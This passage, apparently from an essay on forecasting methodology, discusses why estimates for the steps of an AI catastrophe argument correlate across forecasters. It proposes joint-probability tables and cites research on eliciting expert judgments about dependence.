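| Neither | 40% | 10% |

Suppose two forecasters, Olga and Quentin, both give strong incentives a 50% chance, and both give difficult alignment an 80% chance if incentives are strong. A survey that asked only for these step estimates would record identical answers. But if incentives are weak, Olga's probability for difficult alignment falls to 20%, while Quentin's stays at 80%, because Olga believes the steps depend on each other and Quentin doesn't.

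If uncertainty about a shared driver explains the correlated estimates, most forecasters should, like Olga, change their estimate for the second step depending on whether the first happened. Clara, who gave a 10% chance that alignment was very hard, would put her second step at 43% if the first happened and 21% if it didn't. If mood explains the correlation, forecasters could, like Quentin, give the same estimate either way and still differ from one another on every step. But people who are certain about the driver could also give the same estimate either way, because they have nothing to learn from the first step. Finding no dependence is therefore weaker evidence for mood than finding dependence is for a shared driver.

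The method suits some steps better than others. Disempowerment, as Carlsmith describes it, can't happen unless AI systems first seek power, so one of the four combinations of those two steps is impossible. The number of combinations also doubles with each added step, from eight for three steps to 64 for all six, so two or three at a time is a sensible limit.

People find it hard to judge how events depend on each other. In *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on getting these judgments from experts. They report that people tend to overestimate the chance of two things happening together, and that asking for joint probabilities was the least accurate method in one comparison with real data.

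In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related, and found that asking directly for a correlation worked best. Their subjects judged relationships such as the one between height and weight, where people can picture a whole population. Each step toward a catastrophe happens at most once, so a correlation between two steps may mean little to a forecaster.

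A complete table is easier to fill in consistently than a series of separate questions. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that people's conditional probabilities often broke the rules of probability, and that using a joint probability table made these mistakes significantly less common. Forecasters could divide 100 imagined futures among the four outcomes, then look at the resulting conditional probabilities and correct any they disagree with.

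Training would also help. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, list common errors, including confusing the chance of A given B with the chance of B given A, and seeing a link because one already believes it must exist. They recommend having experts explain their reasoning before they give numbers. This can't guarantee that experts had a link in mind before they were asked, since a gloomy person might invent a reason for her answers when asked to explain them.

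McCaslin and colleagues have asked superforecasters similar questions, but those questions linked events to extinction, not one step to another. A table for two of Carlsmith's steps would take much less work to prepare and could fit into an ordinary panel survey.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can operate together, so a real study would probably find a mixture of the results in the table, which shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause. "Opposed pairs" are pairs of unwelcome events in which one makes the other less likely.

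| Explanation | Mixed battery | Everyone assumes the same driver | Strong evidence about one step | Answers weeks apart | Joint probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared driver | AI steps correlate, asteroids don't; opposed pairs correlate negatively | Correlation fades | Linked steps move, sometimes in opposite directions | Correlation persists | People unsure of the driver report dependence |
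| General outlook | AI and asteroids correlate; opposed pairs lean positive | Correlation remains | Alarming evidence raises estimates for every danger | Persists for temperament, fades for passing moods | No dependence needed |
| Halo effect from a feeling about AI | AI steps correlate, asteroids don't; "unreliable" and "dangerous" go together | Correlation remains | All AI steps move in the same direction | Persists if the feeling is settled | No dependence needed |
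| Pull toward consistency | AI steps correlate, asteroids don't | Correlation remains | Other AI steps drift toward the new conclusion | Fades if the pull arises during the survey | No dependence needed |
| Motivated reasoning | AI steps correlate among people with a stake in the total | Other steps shift to protect the preferred total | Unwelcome evidence has little effect, or other steps shift to offset it | Correlation persists | No dependence needed |
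| Response style | Correlation extends to neutral questions and changes with reversed wording | Correlation remains | Only the step in question moves | Correlation persists | No dependence needed |
| Selection | Correlation differs between the whole sample and each recruited group | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Correlation persists | No dependence needed |
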